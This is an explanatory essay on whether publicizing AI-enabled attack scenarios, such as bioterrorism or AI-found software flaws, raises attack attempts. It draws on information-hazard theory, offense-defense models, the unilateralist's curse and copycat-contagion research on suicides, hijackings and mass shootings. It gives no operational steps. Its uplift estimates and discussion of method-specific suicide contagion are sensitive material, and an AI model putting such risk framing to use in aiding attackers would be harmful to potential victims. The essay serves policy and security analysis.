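# Does publicizing AI-enabled attack scenarios make attempts more likely?

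## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Publicity about AI-enabled attacks includes news reports, research papers, official warnings, demonstrations and stories that describe how someone could use AI to cause serious harm. People who publish this material usually want AI developers, governments and likely targets to prepare, but it can also reach someone willing to carry out such an attack. The question is how often publicity leads to attempts that would not otherwise have happened, and how the harm from those attempts compares with the protection that public awareness brings.

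For example, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Amodei worries that there may be many malicious people of average ability, and that if AI gives them an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. This warning may persuade a legislator to require safeguards, but another reader may learn from it that experts take the attack seriously and that AI might put it within reach. AI developers face the same problem when they report safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of these companies, says that reports on biological tests build trust and let outsiders check the methods, but that they may also increase the risks the tests are meant to measure.

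Nearly all the measured evidence on imitation concerns attacks that happened, whereas AI threat models often describe attacks that have never occurred. Biological terrorism is an extreme case. Since the 1980s only one such attack has killed anyone, the anthrax letters of 2001, according to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. Any estimate of how publicity affects the rate of such attacks therefore has to rely on evidence from other kinds of violence and crime.

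### What gets published

A threat model describes who might attack, how, with what help and to what effect. One example is the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack that has not occurred. It contains two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

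Developers and outside researchers also publish dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, or help a person do it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done hands-on biology attempted a routine genetic-engineering exercise. Some had help from an AI model, and a control group had only the internet.

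A capability demonstration is a video, prototype, paper or other display showing that an AI system can carry out a harmful task. For example, in 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported that a model for designing molecules had produced a range of toxic compounds, including a known nerve agent. Threat models can draw on such demonstrations. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods of risk analysis, cites that report and describes a hypothetical terrorist with access to a similar tool.

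Incident reports describe misuse that has already happened. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Anthropic published that year as an example of AI giving attackers meaningful help. Fiction includes thrillers, films and storylines that researchers invent. For example, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a robotics company in conflict with governments that turns to biological weapons.

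Experts disagree about how much information on AI-enabled threats should be public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies on whether they publish their risk models with dangerous information redacted. It gives one company 10% on this criterion and recommends that it publish step-by-step causal pathways to harm. The Frontier Model Forum would put high-level findings in public reports but share fully specified threat models only within trusted networks, and keep specific model vulnerabilities private. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says a company or country may benefit from telling others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, since they can then help reduce it, but that the methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system may be too sensitive to share.

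### Information hazards, inspiration and uplift

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for these arguments. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon, can create such a risk. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to create the risk, "even without a data-rich detailed specification". Showing that something is possible can by itself make another party more likely to try to repeat it and to succeed.

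An attention hazard arises when pointing to ideas or data that are already public makes people more likely to pursue them. Bostrom reasons that an attacker has to search among countless ways to do harm for one that suits the purpose, and that experts shorten the search when they discuss which attacks they fear most. So the better defenders become at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. But an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may also infer that the idea is valuable.

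Because this definition covers only true information, it leaves out some relevant cases. If a warning exaggerates what AI can do, for example, the exaggerated part does not count as an information hazard, even though it could persuade someone to attempt an attack.

Publicity can affect a would-be attacker in two ways. The inspiration effect is the rise in attempts that comes from people getting an idea or finding it more attractive. Uplift is how much a piece of information or a tool increases a person's ability to carry out an attack. A review by Nonlinear, a project incubator, of writing on information hazards includes a similar distinction between a bad actor who gets a new idea and one who already has the idea and gets the details needed to carry it out.

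A company that redacts every technical step from a threat model removes most of the uplift, but readers still learn which attack the company fears. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, accordingly flags attention hazards as well as information hazards in general.

A common defence of publication is that attackers would have found the information anyway. The chance that they would have is called the counterfactual discovery rate. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate the sources that AI search engines cite, justifies publication partly on the ground that manipulators can already buy the know-how. It also argues that defenders need the measurements more. The researchers withheld their content templates and other tools. But publicly available information can still be unknown to most of the people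 who would misuse it. One essay in Nonlinear's review points out that a typical criminal or terrorist is no mastermind and may learn from others an insight that an expert would call obvious.

### From publication to harm

A simple product shows where publicity could act. For one method of attack, over one year:

expected harm = N × c × a × s × D

Here N is the number of people who intend serious harm, c is the share of them who consider this method, a is the share of those considering it who try it, s is the share of attempts that succeed, and D is the average damage from a success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues use a similar formula for cyberattacks, based on the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage.

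Publicity can change every term. Coverage that makes attackers famous might give a motive to people who had none, which raises N. Bostrom calls this kind of influence a "role model hazard" and gives the example of the link between media reports of prominent suicides and later ones. Idea and attention hazards work mainly on c. Reports that an attack has become easier may raise a even if they are wrong, because people decide whether to try based on what they believe. Technical details can raise s, and a description of the most exposed targets can raise D. But defenders read the same publications, and they can lower s and D by improving security or speeding up emergency response. Attackers who learn of the new defences may give up, which lowers a.

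*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the narrow threat of individuals or very small groups engineering a virus to cause an epidemic. Righetti starts with the people who might have the skill, estimates how many could get through both the laboratory work and the practical obstacles, and then estimates how many of those would try. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could do it today and that the chance of a resulting epidemic is 0.15% a year. If AI became able to coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards, the number would rise to 981,000 and the chance to about 1% a year, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. These figures are judgements informed by case studies and surveys, and the share of capable people who would try is among the hardest to estimate.

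Uplift and inspiration interact in this model. In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the share of science graduates without a biology doctorate who would try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year. Elsewhere in the report, Righetti reasons that a person who expects a project to take three months with a 20% chance of success is more likely to start than one who expects it to take a year with a 1% chance. News of uplift could have some of the same effect on people who have never used the tool.

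Righetti also considers publicity directly. Extensive coverage of a newly discovered virus might prompt several attempts at once. But COVID-19, which received about as much coverage as any event could, does not appear to have made biological weapons more salient to Islamic State or al-Qaeda. This is useful evidence about those two organisations, but Righetti notes that lone attackers may behave differently.

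Other risk models exclude an inspiration effect. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, so AI can change only how many succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lets the number of cyberattacks grow, but it treats the extra attempts that AI enables as a fraction of the existing total.

### More attempts, different methods and more successes

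Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people intend serious violence in a given year. A tenth of them consider a particular method, a fifth of those try it, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. The result is 20 attempts and one success.

Now suppose a widely read article doubles the share who consider the method, resulting in 40 attempts and two successes. If the 20 additional attackers would otherwise have done nothing, the article has caused more attacks. If they would have attacked anyway by some other means, it has caused method substitution, and the total number of attacks is unchanged. A different article might inspire nobody but contain a technical detail that doubles the success rate, resulting in 20 attempts and two successes. Successful attacks by this method rise from one to two in all three cases, so counting only those successes can't distinguish between them.

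Substitution can still increase deaths if the new method is deadlier than the one it replaces. It can also reduce them, because a person who gives up a simple weapon for a difficult one may well fail.

Research on copycat crime suggests that substitution is common. In *Copycat Crime and Copycat Criminals* (2022), the criminologist Ray Surette defines a copycat crime as one whose "occurrence or form" would not have come about without media portrayal of an earlier crime, real or fictional. His definition deliberately includes crimes by people who were going to offend anyway. He had already concluded in *Estimating the Magnitude and Mechanisms of Copycat Crime* (1990), from anecdotes and a literature review, that the media influence criminals' techniques more than their motivation.

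Vehicle attacks on crowds illustrate the difficulty. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Into the Crowd* links attacks with many casualties to apparent surges of copycats, and the University of Kent's *Rise in vehicle attacks a ‘social virus’ spread by media networks* connects the spread of this once-rare method to media coverage. Both findings are about the method, so they don't show how many of the drivers would otherwise have used a knife or a bomb.

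### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can identify a mechanism and the conditions under which it would matter. Bostrom's paper identifies a mechanism but expressly leaves open how common or serious the harms are. A framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe compares how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

Time patterns can reveal contagion, a temporary rise in the rate of an act after an earlier one, whatever the cause. Imitation would produce such a rise, but so would a war or political crisis that provoked all the attacks. Natural experiments are better at isolating the effect of news coverage. They use an outside event, unrelated to the attacks, that changes coverage as if at random. For example, when a distant disaster crowds an attack out of the news, researchers can compare what follows with the aftermath of attacks that received full coverage.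 This is the strongest causal evidence on real attackers, but it measures the effect of more coverage of a real attack, whereas a technical paper about a hypothetical attack has a smaller audience and different content.

Case records, such as confessions, court files and seized documents, can show that a particular publication reached a particular attacker. For example, a 1999 al-Qaeda memo shows that official warnings about biological weapons reached the group. Case records cannot show what share of readers attempt an attack, because nobody records the readers who did nothing. They also mislead when investigators mistake resemblance for imitation. Surette (2015) applied a new measure to a sample of supposed copycat crimes and found that fewer than 40% qualified.

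Researchers can measure uplift in a controlled experiment, as the Los Alamos study set out to do, by giving AI help to one group of volunteers and withholding it from another. They cannot ethically run an experiment to test whether a publication makes people commit mass violence.

Records of AI misuse are the most direct evidence available, but they include only misuse that someone detected and chose to report, and they rarely show where the attacker got the idea. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that data on realised harms directly linked to AI are scarce, which makes it hard to check any risk model against events. More careful record-keeping would not help much with the rarest attacks. Righetti puts the chance that someone capable of the epidemic attack will attempt it at about 1% a year. If publicity doubled that chance,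 the average wait for an attempt would fall from a century to 50 years, but two decades of records would probably show no attempt in either case.

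## Theories of when publication helps attackers more than defenders

Attackers and defenders can read the same publication, so its effect on security depends on which of them can do more with it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide this for AI research. It starts from a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model whose larger versions OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear that people would mass-produce fake news and reviews. Other researchers defended openness with arguments from computer security. They said that malicious actors would easily build such a model themselves, and that defenders had to study the threat to prepare for it. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether arguments that work for software flaws also work for AI.

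### What attackers and defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework begins with how much a publication adds to attackers' ability. It adds little if attackers would have obtained the information anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, so a publisher has to estimate how likely that is. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another team would soon have published the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every team could use it, and all of them would then publish. They advise researchers to make the decision they would want the whole field to make.

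To benefit from a publication, attackers also have to come across it, understand it, and have any necessary money, equipment or skills that it doesn't supply. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Working code widens this zone to include people with little skill, and an insight that only a handful of scientists could have reached widens it to include nearly all experts.

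The same considerations apply to defenders. A warning about a hidden weakness may help them a great deal, but if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, they already know about it. The benefit also depends on how many more people start working on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and whether defenders can afford to deploy it widely. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems, building by building. The balance is even worse for nuclear weapons, because knowing how to design a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

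These factors concern ability, so in the formula for expected harm they mostly affect the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. But a person may already know every fact in an article and still become more willing to attack after reading how much the method frightens experts. The argument that attackers would have found the information anyway is therefore a good answer to worries about uplift but only a partial answer to worries about inspiration.

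### Whether the lessons of software carry over to AI

Disclosure works unusually well for software flaws because a developer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse more often exploits social habits, which are much harder to change. In their example, criminals committed fraud by using synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that a patch can't change. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and flagging many innocent ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

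By 2026, publishing software flaws favored defenders less than it once had. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions under which the usual practice of warning the developer first and the public later protects people. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the developer must patch it before someone else finds it, and users must install the patch before attackers can use it to work out what the flaw was. AI makes all three harder to meet. Attackers can now search for flaws cheaply, and the time they need to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's similar argument that AI agents can build a working attack from public clues about a flaw. If so, leaving details out of a publication protects users less than it used to.

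Defenders have also struggled to keep up with the flaws AI finds. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, so that they could secure their software first. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, states that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. The count came early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, and companies fixing their own code moved faster. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025, and that outages at several large organisations suggested hurried patches were breaking things. Knowing about a weakness is of limited use to defenders who can't yet remove it, which is the problem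 Shevlane and Dafoe saw in social systems.

Their doubts about detecting social attacks may have been too strong in some settings. Anthropic describes a bank where Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. But a bank has good reason to check large payments, while a family that gets a call from a familiar voice has no system for checking it.

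AI has also moved both edges of the Goldilocks zone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited training in biology used language models to perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. Such help brings less skilled readers into the zone. At the upper edge, AI makes capable attackers less dependent on publications. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who had a tool for exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Google believes the attacker developed the tool with AI. The security company VulnCheck found 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that defenders can also find the same flaws independently. For publications about weapons, the change at the lower edge probably matters more because novices far outnumber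 experts, provided that AI can also help with the practical work.

Landolt and colleagues conclude that it matters when each side gets a new AI model. In their simulation, an attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. When both sides receive each new model at once, attacks become about a quarter more frequent between GPT-4o, from 2024, and Mythos Preview, and defenders end up hardly better off. If defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers remain one generation behind, the frequency falls by about a quarter. The success rates came from a panel of experts simulated by a language model, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size. The paper concerns the release of AI models, but its reasoning also applies to warnings, where telling defenders first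 can be more useful than giving everyone more information.

### Biology and the missing idea

Biologists had to decide whether to publish potentially dangerous information before most AI developers did. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) reject the common view that openness and secrecy are two ends of a single scale. Much biological information is useful for both medicine and misuse, and most of it builds on what is already public, so nobody can sort it neatly into safe and dangerous. The danger also depends on who is likely to read it. A hostile state could misuse a finding that a terrorist lacks the equipment to apply.

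Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution, which limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to discover that the toxin was less dangerous than it seemed. Late secrecy can be worse than none, because a public dispute over whether a paper should have been published draws attention to it.

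Lewis and colleagues would therefore look for the form of disclosure that helps defenders most relative to attackers. For instance, researchers might check who receives sensitive data, or publish a finding without pointing out how someone could misuse it.

Their account also explains how an idea without technical detail can be dangerous. They compare a harmful project to a puzzle, in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous one to publish. For a sophisticated group, that piece is usually technical, and the group will already have thought of the general idea. But if there are many unsophisticated attackers, a lot of them would never think of the idea on their own. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out that researchers who search for threats will come up with riskier ideas than other people do.

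A 2001 dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether an idea was what attackers lacked. Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations found that a virus they had modified killed even vaccinated mice, and some experts feared that their paper would help someone make smallpox resistant to vaccines. Another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable. If so, competent specialists had little to learn from the paper, though less knowledgeable readers might still have learned that the approach was worth trying. Other experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs.

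Lewis and colleagues note that information also becomes more hazardous when a technique it relies on gets cheaper. If AI models supply more of the technical information, an idea of what to attempt becomes a larger part of what an attacker still lacks.

### The unilateralist's curse

Often several teams know the same thing, and any one of them can publish it. Suppose three teams independently discover a weakness, and all of them want to reduce harm. Publishing it would do more harm than good, with a net value of −1. The teams estimate that value at −2.0, −1.2 and +0.2. The average of their estimates is correct, but the third team publishes because its own estimate is positive.

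Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse this problem. Let p be the chance that one team mistakes a harmful publication for a beneficial one. That team holds back with probability 1 − p, and if the errors are independent, all N teams hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them publishes is therefore

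P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability p that a given team wrongly judges publication to be beneficial is about 16%. The probability P that at least one team publishes is about 50% with four teams and 82% with ten. This happens even though no team is selfish and the teams are not too optimistic on average. Beneficial publications are not withheld too often in the same way, because only one team has to judge correctly for them to be released.

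Real teams may lean towards publishing. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that a surprising attack is easier to present as a research contribution than a gradual improvement in defence, which gives researchers a career reason to see the benefits of publishing an attack. However, teams that rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so each additional team raises the risk by less than the formula implies.

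*Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis, 2018) asks whether the recreation of an extinct relative of smallpox was a case of the unilateralist's curse, since it takes only one scientist in 100 to pursue work that the others would leave alone. Papers on AI raise the same problem on a smaller scale. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' biological abilities, acknowledges an attention hazard, leaves out one sensitive prompt and concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks. The novice-uplift researchers also acknowledge an attention hazard and justify publication as an early warning. Both judgements may well be correct, but the curse arises when the team that wants to publish also decides whether it should.

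Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Teams can pool their evidence, although this may spread the information in dispute. Each team can also require a margin of safety that grows with the number of others who could publish. Under the paper's assumptions, two teams should each publish only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and four teams only if it exceeds one standard deviation. The teams can also vote. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes review committees for withheld material, with an outside reviewer for the more important claims and a public log of each restriction. Such a committee would need to avoid giving every member a veto, because the most pessimistic member would then decide and useful warnings would stay secret too often.

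Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers raises a serious objection to deferring to the group. The papers showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, yet most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may be more likely to remember unilateral acts that turned out well. They also concede that the unilateralist's curse may move an overly deferential culture closer to the right amount of disclosure.

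### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 people who intend serious harm, 5% consider a certain method in a given year and 2% of those try it, which makes one attempt. A publication raises the share who consider the method to 10%, so there are two attempts. Defenders also read it, and their improvements cut the chance that an attempt succeeds from 10% to 4%. The expected number of successful attacks therefore falls from 0.10 to 0.08, even though the number of attempts doubles.

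To break even, the chance of success has to fall by the same factor by which attempts rise. Here that means 5%.

| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Publication with a strong defence | 2 | 4% | 0.08 |
| Publication with a break-even defence | 2 | 5% | 0.10 |
| Publication with a weak defence | 2 | 7% | 0.14 |
| Strong defence, but 3% of those who consider the method try it | 3 | 4% | 0.12 |

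Delay makes a large difference. If attempts double immediately, the strong defence has to arrive within two months for the first year to break even. If it takes six months, that year has 0.14 expected successes, 0.04 more than without publication. Expected successes are then 0.02 a year lower than without publication, so offsetting the first year's increase takes two more years. But if interest in the method fades after the first year and attempts drop back to one, the reduction is 0.06 a year and offsets the increase in eight months. Publication is therefore easier to justify when the defence remains effective after interest in the method fades.

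Defences also spread unevenly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations that are slow to update their security. If half the targets in the example never adopt the defence and attackers choose targets at random, the average chance of success is 7%, the same as with the weak defence in the table. If attackers seek out the unprotected half, the chance stays at 10% and expected successes double from 0.10 to 0.20.

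Even a failed attempt can injure people or cause panic. The publication in the original example does net harm if a failed attempt causes more than about 2% as much damage as a successful one, because in expectation it adds 1.02 failures and prevents only 0.02 successes. An attempted intrusion that a firewall blocks may cause almost no damage, but a failed bombing can easily exceed that threshold.

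Publication helps attackers less if some of them would have discovered the method anyway. If half of the additional people who consider the method would have learned of it elsewhere that year, there would have been 1.5 attempts and 0.15 expected successes without publication. Publication then prevents nearly half of those expected successes, and the defence needs to lower the chance of success only to 7.5% for publication to break even.

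### The case that publicity adds little

Some security experts think that almost no would-be attackers lack only an idea. In 2006 the security writer Bruce Schneier invited readers to invent far-fetched terrorist plots, and some people complained that the contest gave terrorists ideas. Adweek quotes the reply that such ideas are plentiful and "The hard part is execution." Stanford CIS (2006), a centre for internet law, compared the complaint to the dispute over software flaws, in which supporters of disclosure argue that attackers will eventually find a flaw anyway. *New York Times Movie-Plot Threat Contest* (Schneier 2007) quotes a blogger who asked readers for attack ideas as a public service, because far more opponents of terrorism than terrorists would read them.

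The argument about execution is strongest for difficult physical work. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that making orthopoxviruses would remain technically challenging even after the horsepox researchers published, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker. If hardly anyone can carry out a method, doubling the number of people who consider it does little to raise the risk. Withholding information, meanwhile, hinders people who would have worked on a defence, as the botulinum case suggests.

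But some attack ideas are better or better known than others, and attention hazards exist because attackers have so many to choose from. Publication can also help attackers more than defenders even when most readers are peaceful. In the example above, one additional attacker among 1,000 hostile people doubled the attempts, and a million well-meaning readers would not offset that unless some of them could fix the weakness. Skill is also a less reliable barrier than it was in 2006, at least for work done on a computer.

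Biosecurity experts disagree about how widely to share information. Of the 11 whose views appear in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, one favours sharing more, if responsibly, while another would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary. People may disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. A state weapons programme employs specialists who can find most ideas on their own, so secrecy mainly hinders its opponents. A lone attacker with modest skills and an AI model is much more likely to lack those ideas.

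## Do attacks cluster in time after earlier ones?

If publicity about an attack leads other people to attempt one, attacks should become more frequent for a while after one makes the news. Researchers have looked for this pattern in the dates of suicides, aircraft hijackings and mass killings. They disagree about whether it exists and what produces it, and attacks can come close together without one causing another.

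### Suicide reporting

Suicide is the best-studied case, with more than 150 studies of how media reports affect it. In *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), the sociologist David Phillips compared the number of US suicides after front-page newspaper stories about a suicide with the number in the same months of other years. Suicides rose after the stories, and rose more when a story received more publicity. Phillips named this the Werther effect, after a Goethe novel whose hero kills himself. The novel reportedly set off a wave of suicides among young men in the 1770s.

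Later studies disagreed. Steven Stack reviewed 55 of them and found that only 36% identified a Werther effect. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, screened the literature more strictly and combined the 20 studies with the lowest risk of bias. Total suicides were 13% higher (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%) in the period after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, typically about four weeks. When the reports included the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). For suicide reporting in general, each additional article was associated with a 0.2% increase in suicides, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

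The result for general reporting is limited evidence that such reporting is safe. It comes from five studies, which typically counted deaths for only a day after the articles appeared and grouped very different kinds of story together. The confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 0.8% per article, or about 8% for ten articles.

Method substitution alone can't explain the rise in total suicides after a celebrity's death, because it would leave the total unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a month die by suicide in a region, 25 of them by the method in the story. A 30% rise in that method adds seven or eight deaths, but a 13% rise in the total adds 13. Some of the additional deaths must then involve other methods, so the coverage didn't only change the method used by people who had already decided to die. But the studies followed deaths for at most two months,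 so they can't show how many of these people would have died later without the coverage.

The 13% figure may be too high. Small studies that found no effect appear to be missing from the published literature, and when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues added studies with a more serious risk of bias, the estimate fell to 10%. All the studies compare deaths before and after a report, so they cannot prove that the report caused the change. But the increase was 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of other celebrities, some of whom were regional politicians few people would have known. Imitation would produce that difference if people identify more with entertainers.

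The effect of a story on suicides also depends on its content. Reports about people who got through a suicidal crisis may prevent deaths, which researchers call the Papageno effect. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) cites an earlier study that linked stories about coping to decreases in suicide and stories describing a method to increases. Guidelines for journalists therefore discourage detail about methods and encourage stories of recovery. None of the studies in the 2020 analysis separated these two kinds of story, so their averages may combine harmful and protective effects.

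Suicide reports reach an unusually large number of people who are already at risk. In one American survey, 4% of adults, or 9.4 million people, had seriously considered suicide in the previous year, and 2.7 million had made a plan. A small change in this group's behaviour produces enough deaths for researchers to measure. Far fewer people consider a mass killing, and they usually need longer to prepare.

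### Hijackings that succeeded and hijackings that failed

Hijacking an aircraft takes planning and puts other people in danger, so it is a closer comparison. In *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986), Robert Holden modelled the rate of hijacking attempts in the United States from 1968 to 1972 as a function of earlier hijackings. Successful American hijackings led to more attempts of the same type, whether the hijacker had forced the plane to fly to another country or extorted a ransom. Holden found no such effect from failed attempts or from hijackings abroad.

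Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) reached a similar conclusion with a different method, which estimates how the risk of a new hijacking attempt changes over time. Attempts became more frequent after several hijackings close together, but only if those hijackings had succeeded.

Failed hijackings also made the news, so the contrast suggests that would-be hijackers responded to evidence that the method worked, and that hearing about it was not enough. In the formula for expected harm, such evidence would raise the share of people considering a method who go on to try it. But successful hijackings may also have stayed in the news longer, and the dates alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right. They also can't rule out method substitution, since someone who copied a ransom hijacking might otherwise have robbed a bank.

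### How a self-exciting model works

Most recent research on mass killings uses self-exciting models, also known as Hawkes processes. Seismologists use them to study aftershocks. The model assumes that events occur at some background rate and that each event temporarily raises the rate of further ones. A common version is

λ(t) = μ + Σ (n/T) e^(−(t − tᵢ)/T)

Here λ(t) is the expected number of events per day at time t, μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. Each event directly triggers an average of n further events, after an average delay of T days. The rate jumps by n/T after each event and then declines towards the background rate. Researchers find the values of μ, n and T that make the observed dates most likely, then test whether the model fits significantly better than one in which n is zero.

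Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, applied this model to 232 US incidents between 2006 and 2013 in which someone killed at least four people. For the 176 that involved firearms, they concluded that each killing triggered at least 0.30 others (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56), after an average of 13 days. For a separate set of 188 school shootings, they estimated that each triggered 0.22 more, also after about 13 days.

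Thirteen days is the average delay, and the risk continues after that. In the model, 63% of the triggered killings happen by day 13 and 90% by day 30. The average is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from four to 47 days.

Killings that an earlier one triggered can trigger others in turn. If each event directly triggers 0.30 more, the original leads to 0.30 events, those lead to 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and so on. The expected total, including the original, is

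1 + 0.30 + 0.30² + 0.30³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 1.43

For every ten killings that would have happened anyway, there are therefore about 14 in total. The confidence interval runs from 1.14 to 2.27 total killings per original killing, so the total could be anywhere from about 11 to 23.

Towers and colleagues inferred the role of news coverage without measuring it, partly because killings that were close together in time were no closer geographically than others. CDC's *Background and Rationale* (2024), guidance from the US public health agency, similarly separates suicide clusters in one place, such as a school, from clusters in time that are spread across a wide area. National news could produce the second pattern, but so could a national crisis.

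They also found no significant contagion among shootings with three or fewer deaths, and suggested that these are too common to attract much attention. But the estimate for these shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.62. The data were too noisy to show whether deadlier attacks are more contagious.

### The dispute over mass killings

Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, analysed the same 232 killings and found no short-term contagion in either of two tests. They compared the clusters in the real dates with those in 500 sets of random dates, and they compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention. They allowed that copycat effects might exist over longer periods.

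The two results differ because the studies used different tests. Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, point out that Lankford and Tomek relied mainly on how many killings came within 14 days of the previous one. Mass killings happened every 12.5 days on average, so most would fall within that window by chance. Random dates would put 69% of killings there. The contagion model predicts 71%, which matches the actual figure, but a few hundred events are too few to distinguish 71% from 69%. The model predicts more killings than chance mainly in the first few days after a killing, and counting over two weeks hides most of that difference.

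Towers and colleagues then tested both models on 102 killings that happened after the original data ended. The contagion model again fitted better, because more killings happened within a few days of an earlier one than chance would predict. The better fit is good evidence of bunching, since neither side had used these killings to build its model. It doesn't show what caused the bunching, because in the rival model killings were equally likely at any time.

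*Random Acts of Violence* (King and Jacobson, 2017) examined 323 mass killings from 2006 to 2016 and found that, within a single type such as family killings or public killings, the time since the last event did not help predict the next one. *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion* (Hornberger, King and Jacobson, 2025) used a different method and detected some evidence of a subtle contagion effect among public mass killings, but no prominent one.

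By contrast, Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, found more contagion than Towers had. The usual model assumes that the effect fades exponentially, so it is poorly suited to capturing delays of several months. Their nonparametric model, which they applied to four American databases, instead estimates the effect separately for each interval after a shooting, such as the first two weeks or the following months.

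| Database | Years used | Shootings | Further shootings triggered by each | Number of those within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign | 2005–2013 | 477 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Stanford | 1999–2016 | 262 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Gun Violence Archive | 2012–2020 | 2,669 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
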